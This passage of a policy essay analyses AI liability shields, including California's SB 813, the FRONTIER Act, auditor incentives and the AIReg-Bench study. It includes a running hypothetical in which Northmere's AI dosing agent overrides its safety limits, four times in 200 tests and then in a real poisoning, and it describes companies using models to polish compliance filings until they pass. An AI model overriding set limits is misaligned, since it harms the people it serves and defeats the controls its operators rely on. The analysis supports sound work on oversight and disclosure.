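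California's government now wants to rely less on companies' promises. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) reports the state's recommendations that it set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and expand incident reporting. These recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom used the announcement to attack President Trump's approach to AI. He has, however, already signed SB 813, which sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems. An early version of that bill gave certified developers a defense against injury claims, but the governor's summary of the signed law doesn't mention one.

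### Compliance documents written to order

Writing a convincing technical document used to take someone who understood the system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small, cheap language model can now do it. The researchers wanted to test whether language models could judge compliance with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but hardly any real documentation was public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write fictional documentation.

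The model first described imaginary AI systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and traffic safety. For each system and each of five articles of the Act, it then planned whether and how the system would violate that article. Finally, it wrote the kind of document a company might give its compliance assessor. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward violations. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt for plausibility, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

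None of the systems existed, so an excerpt might describe careful testing of a hiring tool that was never built or tested. The experiment shows that a document can sound like the work of a competent company even when no company exists. The raters knew their task and weren't trying to catch a fraud, so the results don't show that an inspector would be fooled.

The same legal experts also rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 to 5, and ten language models did the same. The researchers measured how well each model agreed with the experts' median rating, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scores ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rating was within one point of the experts' median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

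The experts agreed less with one another, at 0.651 on a similar scale. This doesn't mean that Gemini judged better than the lawyers, because a median smooths out individual disagreements and is easier to match than any one person's opinion. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5, which shows that honest assessors can read the same document and disagree about whether the system it describes is legal. If a shield depends on an assessor's reading, a company may be able to improve its chances by choosing the assessor.

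Some models' ratings were too generous, including those of o3 mini, which rated 54 percent of the excerpts above the experts' median and under 2 percent below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical, its ratings became less generous but matched the experts' less well on every other measure. A regulator that used a lenient model to sort filings might pass many that a lawyer would question.

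More seriously, the lawyers and the models both judged only the text. They could tell whether a document described a compliant system but not whether the description was true. A company with the same kind of model could draft a protocol, have the model score it, revise the weak passages and repeat until it passed, without changing its product.

When detailed documents took a lot of work to write, a good one was some evidence that the company was careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of 200 developers are careful, and that before models could draft protocols, 90 percent of the careful developers and 30 percent of the careless ones filed a detailed one. That makes 90 careful and 30 careless filers, so a regulator who saw a detailed protocol could be 75 percent confident that it came from a careful company. If a model then writes protocols for anyone who asks, and the shares rise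 to 95 and 90 percent, the regulator's confidence falls to about 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent it would have without seeing the protocol. The same thing happens whenever careless companies find it almost as easy to file as careful ones do.

A shield makes this worse because it gives careless companies a reason to file. A careless developer that might not otherwise bother with a protocol, even one a model could write in a minute, will certainly file one if it removes 80 percent of the developer's liability.

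Using models to draft filings cheaply also has benefits. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, a heavier burden for a startup than for Google. A model working from real test logs could write a more accurate report than a tired engineer, and could update it each time the product changed. Regulators could also use models, for instance to compare a new filing with a company's last five and list the contradictions.

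More documents would not always mean better ones. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest filling the gap they found on Hugging Face with templates, automated checks and possibly language models that add the missing compliance information to existing cards. They note that this assumes the models comply. If the site adopted the idea, the share of cards that mention the Act could rise from 0.033 percent to nearly 100 percent within a month, even if no model changed.

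As polished text becomes less informative, regulators will have to rely more on evidence that a company can't produce just by writing. Test logs are better than a summary, but a language model can invent 200 logs almost as easily as one paragraph. A result that somebody else can reproduce is harder to fake. If an inspector ran Northmere's 200 simulated jobs on the same version of the agent and counted 30 overrides, Northmere would have to explain the 26 missing from its report.

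## How to draft a shield that rewards honesty, and how to test one after an accident

A shield rewards honesty only if a developer that publishes "four in 200" is better protected than one that leaves the figure out. To achieve this, a drafter has to decide which legal claims the shield weakens and by how much, what the developer must do in return, who checks that it has done so, what forfeits the protection, and when the protection ends. After an accident, a judge or regulator has to find out what the developer did and knew, and then decide whether it qualifies.

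### Which claims to weaken, and how far

Fines for breaking the AI law itself are the safest liability to reduce, because lower fines take nothing from people like Reyes. A developer facing $400 million in damages may not care much about a small fine, but leniency would be worth having if the fine were large. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

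Weakening injury claims gives companies a stronger reason to take part, but it leaves victims to bear more of their losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes no side on such shields, but finds the case for them strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in a way that best practices could not have prevented. Nobody misused Northmere's agent, so a drafter who followed that reasoning would not weaken Reyes's claim.

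The drafter also has to specify which defendants the shield protects. The first version of California's SB 813 protected everyone in the chain from developer to user. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the developer. Only intentional misconduct removed the protection, so the company would have been better off not looking for problems.

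SB 813 became much weaker on its way into law. In March 2025 it gave developers an affirmative defense. By May it gave only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The text Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Consumer lawyers had told the Senate that courts could already weigh such evidence, so the final clause gives developers little they didn't have. Because the clause makes the mere fact of an audit relevant, a court should make sure the jury also hears what the auditor found.

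Between these extremes, a drafter could block only punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Reyes would still recover her medical costs and lost wages. New Jersey does this for drugs approved by the FDA, unless the maker knowingly withheld or misrepresented information that the agency required. But a merely careless company rarely faces punitive damages, so it would gain little from this shield.

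### What should earn the protection

Protecting a company because it filed the right documents is cheap to administer and gives the company certainty, but a regulator learns very little from a document that a language model can write. If a company has filed, the regulator might reasonably give it a warning instead of a fine for a formatting mistake or a missed deadline, but filing shouldn't affect an injury claim.

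Protection for verified conduct costs more and gives the regulator more information. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan under which companies would volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care in a particular area, such as children's safety, and receive some protection from liability. The certifier might verify the wrong conduct, however. It could confirm that Northmere ran 200 simulated jobs without checking whether any of them involved a backlog.

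A drafter can also protect the disclosure of a specific failure, as the environmental and aviation programs do. The regulator then learns something it didn't know. But Northmere could report the four overrides, get the protection and keep selling the agent, so the protection should depend on Northmere also warning its customers and either fixing the fault or limiting the agent's use by a set date. If Northmere doesn't have a fix yet, it could still qualify by telling the waterworks not to use the agent for backlogs.

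### Who checks, who pays and who is liable for a bad check

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The very largest would also hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Northmere promised only to "test and mitigate", so it might pass the audit but fail the verification. A shield that affects injury claims should require the verification.

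Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than a legislature can rewrite a statute. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for the developer, the verifier and the standard-setting body to be separate. States are moving slowly. Virginia has ordered a study and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot program, Fathom (2026) reports. California's voluntary scheme takes effect in January, but the state has until 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Because California has no approved verifiers yet, a shield that required one would not protect any developer today.

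Developers are the obvious ones to charge for checks, since they create the risk. SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Northmere therefore can't pay a bonus for a pass, but it can still hire a more lenient verifier next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they examine may become rubber stamps. It suggests studying payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

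An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports pooled payment. Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a system that assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their readings. Auditors under this system were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment tested these changes together, it doesn't show how much the payment rule contributed, but a drafter could copy all of them.

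Verifiers may need some legal protection too, because they are tiny compared with the companies they examine and one large judgment could bankrupt them. *Frontier AI Auditing* also raises the concern that a developer might sue an auditor whose honest findings hurt its share price. It recommends a safe harbor for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow best practices, but warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

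The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers mainly from lawsuits by victims. Verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. But the immunity doesn't clearly cover a developer's lawsuit over a critical report. A better rule would protect verifiers that criticize a developer in good faith and hold verifiers liable, perhaps up to a fixed amount, for recklessly passing a dangerous product.

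The bill seems to avoid the gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would block new state rules on auditing and transparency for catastrophic risks but preserve generally applicable state laws. Those should include negligence law, so victims could still sue the developer. If a legislature also gave the developer immunity, victims might have nobody to sue.

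### What should forfeit the protection

A rule against false statements is necessary but wouldn't catch Northmere, whose report was literally true. The FRONTIER Act has better wording, under which a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about a required subject in its transparency reports. Northmere wrote that it had "taken steps against" overrides, and most readers would assume the steps had largely worked. The bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

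The word "knowingly" creates a problem in a large company, because the person who writes the report may not have seen the tests. A drafter can solve this by specifying that the company is treated as knowing whatever its testing and safety staff knew.

If developers can lose the shield for omitting any hazard, they will list every imaginable fault to be safe. The shield could instead require a developer to disclose only the serious failures it has seen in uses it sells the product for, with the number of tests and failures for each. Northmere could do this in one line. If Northmere later learned that the line was wrong, it should have a short period to correct the mistake without losing protection, since otherwise it would have a reason to leave the mistake alone.

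A company should also lose protection for ignoring its own framework, though this rule gives it another reason to promise little. A regulator can weaken that incentive by setting minimum contents for every framework, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Forgiving small departures that had nothing to do with the harm also helps. A company that lied on purpose should lose the whole shield, even if the lie concerned a different hazard, because lies are hard to discover and the penalty has to make up for that.

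A state shield is safer from federal preemption if a developer forfeits it for deceiving the state or the public, rather than a federal agency. In *Buckman*, the Supreme Court left it to the FDA to punish companies that deceive it, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a state court may decide that a company had deceived the agency.

### When the protection should end

A check covers one version of a product in one kind of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding is no longer valid. A shield could end when the same events occur.

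Under an early version of SB 813, the defense depended only on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened. Critics told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer would keep its defense even while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate and the attorney general was removing the certifier. Suspending the protection as soon as the certifier gives notice would fix this.

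Strict expiry might lead a company to put off a safety fix to avoid losing its certificate. The drafter can allow urgent fixes right away and give the company, say, 30 days to have them checked.

### Cost, capture and lost certainty

Good checks are expensive, and few people can do them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that specialized organizations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. It also acknowledges that some startups might drop a product to avoid an audit. Industry groups called the field "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, fears that California will add its own audit rules while national and international standards are still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

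One reply is to limit mandatory checks to companies that can afford them. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would examine only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A voluntary shield raises a different problem, because a startup that can't afford the check keeps its ordinary liability while competing with a large company that has paid to reduce its own. Cheaper checks for narrow products would help, as would accepting one report under several laws, which SB 813 encourages.

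Capture is a more serious objection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards, and noted that Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, counted itself among the few organizations likely to qualify. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that verifiers will compete on their reputations and lose their licenses for shoddy work.

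The argument about reputation is weak, because the customers are the developers. The think tank itself points out that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or expensive, and a thorough verifier may well be both. Losing a license is a better deterrent. Under the bill, a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe would lose its license unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. But the harm may already have happened by then. The government could catch bad work earlier by having a second verifier repeat some assessments, which the bill allows.

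Developers will also complain that so many exceptions leave them little certainty, and they have a point about vague conditions such as "best practices". But Northmere knows whether it left out a figure, and it can find out which version it is selling. A regulator could add certainty by confirming in advance that a filing covers the required subjects, without vouching for the facts in it.

### Protecting the report instead of the company

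Lawmakers can also keep liability for the harm unchanged and limit how others may use a candid report. Northmere could report the four overrides to a regulator. Reyes could still sue for everything she lost, but her lawyers couldn't show the jury that report.

American law already does this in other fields. If Northmere fitted valves after the accident, Reyes generally couldn't use the repair to prove that Northmere had been careless, because allowing that might make companies slow to repair things. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though courts admit its investigators' factual findings. Hospitals can keep many of their reports to patient safety organizations out of court, but not the patient's original medical records.

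The rule is fair to victims because it shields the report but not the original records. Reyes could not use the report, but she could still demand the logs of the 200 simulated jobs and question the engineers who ran them. Her lawyers would object that jurors understand a frank admission better than a log, but without the rule Northmere might never have written the admission.

Suppose that after an accident Northmere has an 80 percent chance of being held liable if it never reports the overrides, because the logs may come out anyway, and a 90 percent chance if the jury sees its report. Using the earlier figures, its expected liability without the valves is $6.4 million if it stays silent and $7.2 million if it reports. Keeping the report out of court removes the $0.8 million that reporting would add. Northmere would still install the valves, because they would save it $4.8 million in expected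 liability and cost $4 million. An 80 percent cut in liability would have reduced that saving to $0.96 million, less than the valves cost.

The rule encourages Northmere to report what it has recorded, but it doesn't encourage Northmere to keep records in the first place. The law also needs to require companies to keep test logs, and courts need to presume that any missing logs would have hurt the company's case. Companies could also try to hide old evidence by copying it into a protected report, so the protection should never cover records that exist separately. If Northmere cites its own report to show how careful it was, Reyes should be able to use the rest of it. A report that Northmere knew was false should get no protection.

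Drafters must decide separately whether to keep reports secret. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents and exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption limits what the government must release, but by itself it wouldn't stop Reyes from demanding the same document from Northmere. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but the town needed the figure even more than the regulator did. A company that wants its reports kept secret should first have to warn the customers at risk.

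### Testing Northmere's shield

Suppose the state's AI law gives developers an affirmative defense against negligence claims if they file a safety report and follow their protocol. Suppose it also contains this clause:

> The defense covers only the version described in the report. A developer loses the defense by knowingly filing a false or misleading report, omitting a known serious failure in the use that caused the harm, failing to correct an error within 14 days of discovering it, or departing from its protocol in a way that contributed to the harm.

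Reyes sues, and Northmere claims the defense. Her lawyers should first demand that Northmere preserve the exact model, its instructions and all its logs, because a developer may replace a model within weeks. They should also ask the judge to let them see enough of Northmere's records to test the defense before the judge rules on it. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier ask a court to dismiss a case before the verifier has to hand over any documents. If developers had the same right, Reyes would have to prove what Northmere hid without seeing its records.

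The judge first checks whether the law covers the harm, and it does, because it covers personal injury. Northmere's report describes version 2.1 of the agent, but the waterworks was running 2.2. The judge can't tell from the product name whether the defense extends to 2.2, and so needs the release records, the instructions given to each version, and a digital fingerprint of the files on the town's system. If these show that the update changed only the colors on the operator's screen, the defense covers 2.2, because the part that controls dosing is unchanged from the version Northmere described.

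The judge next checks whether the report was true on the day Northmere filed it, by comparing each sentence with the test results that existed then and reading the earlier drafts. Every sentence is literally true, but one draft included "four in 200", and a sales manager had deleted it with the comment "they'll ask about this". That is strong evidence that Northmere meant to mislead. The omission would look much more innocent if the state's form had no space for test results. Northmere may refuse to hand over its lawyers' comments, but if it argues that it relied on their advice, it will generally have to disclose that advice.

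The judge then checks whether Northmere did what it described. The judge needs the original dated logs, not just a signed statement that the tests took place, and an independent expert should run the same 200 jobs on the preserved version. If the expert counts five overrides, that is close enough to four to suggest that the logs are genuine. Northmere promised only to "test and mitigate", and it tested and added an instruction, so it passes this step.

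Finding out what Northmere knew takes more searching. Reyes's lawyers ask for engineers' messages, other customers' complaints and the list of known bugs. They find an email, sent two weeks before the filing, in which an engineer pointed out that all four overrides happened while the agent was clearing a backlog. Northmere sold the agent for that job. It therefore knew of a serious failure in the use that hurt Reyes, and left it out of the filing.

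Finally, the judge must decide whether the gap between the report and the facts contributed to the harm. The agent's log for that night should show whether it overrode the limit as it did in the tests, and the expert can replay the night's instructions to confirm this. The judge also needs to know what the town would have done if it had been given the figure. If its engineers testify that they had a manual valve that could cap the dose, and purchasing records confirm that they had used it with an earlier system whose maker had warned them, then the omission probably contributed to the poisoning.

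Northmere loses the defense, but small changes in the facts could have saved it or defeated it sooner.

| If the facts were different | What happens to the defense |
|---|---|
| The update had changed how the agent schedules doses | It fails at the first step, even if the report was completely honest |
| The report had included "four in 200" and the backlog problem | It survives, although Northmere released a dangerous agent |
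| The engineer had noticed the backlog problem after the filing, a week before the accident | It survives if the report was otherwise honest, because Northmere still had time to correct it |
| A broken chlorine sensor had caused the overdose | It survives an innocent omission, but not a deliberately misleading report |

The second row is a reason to think hard before giving a defense this strong to a company that only files a report. A drafter trying to protect honest developers without leaving Reyes without compensation could limit the defense to punitive damages, or require a verifier to approve the agent for clearing backlogs.

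A regulator would follow the same steps but could usually stop before the last one, because it can fine Northmere for a misleading report even if nobody was hurt. A prosecutor would care most about the email and the deleted figure, and about which executives had seen them.

Losing the defense doesn't make Northmere liable. Reyes still has to prove that releasing the agent was careless and that the overdose made her ill. The evidence that defeated the defense will help her prove carelessness, but she needs her medical records and the waterworks' chlorine readings to prove that the overdose caused her illness.
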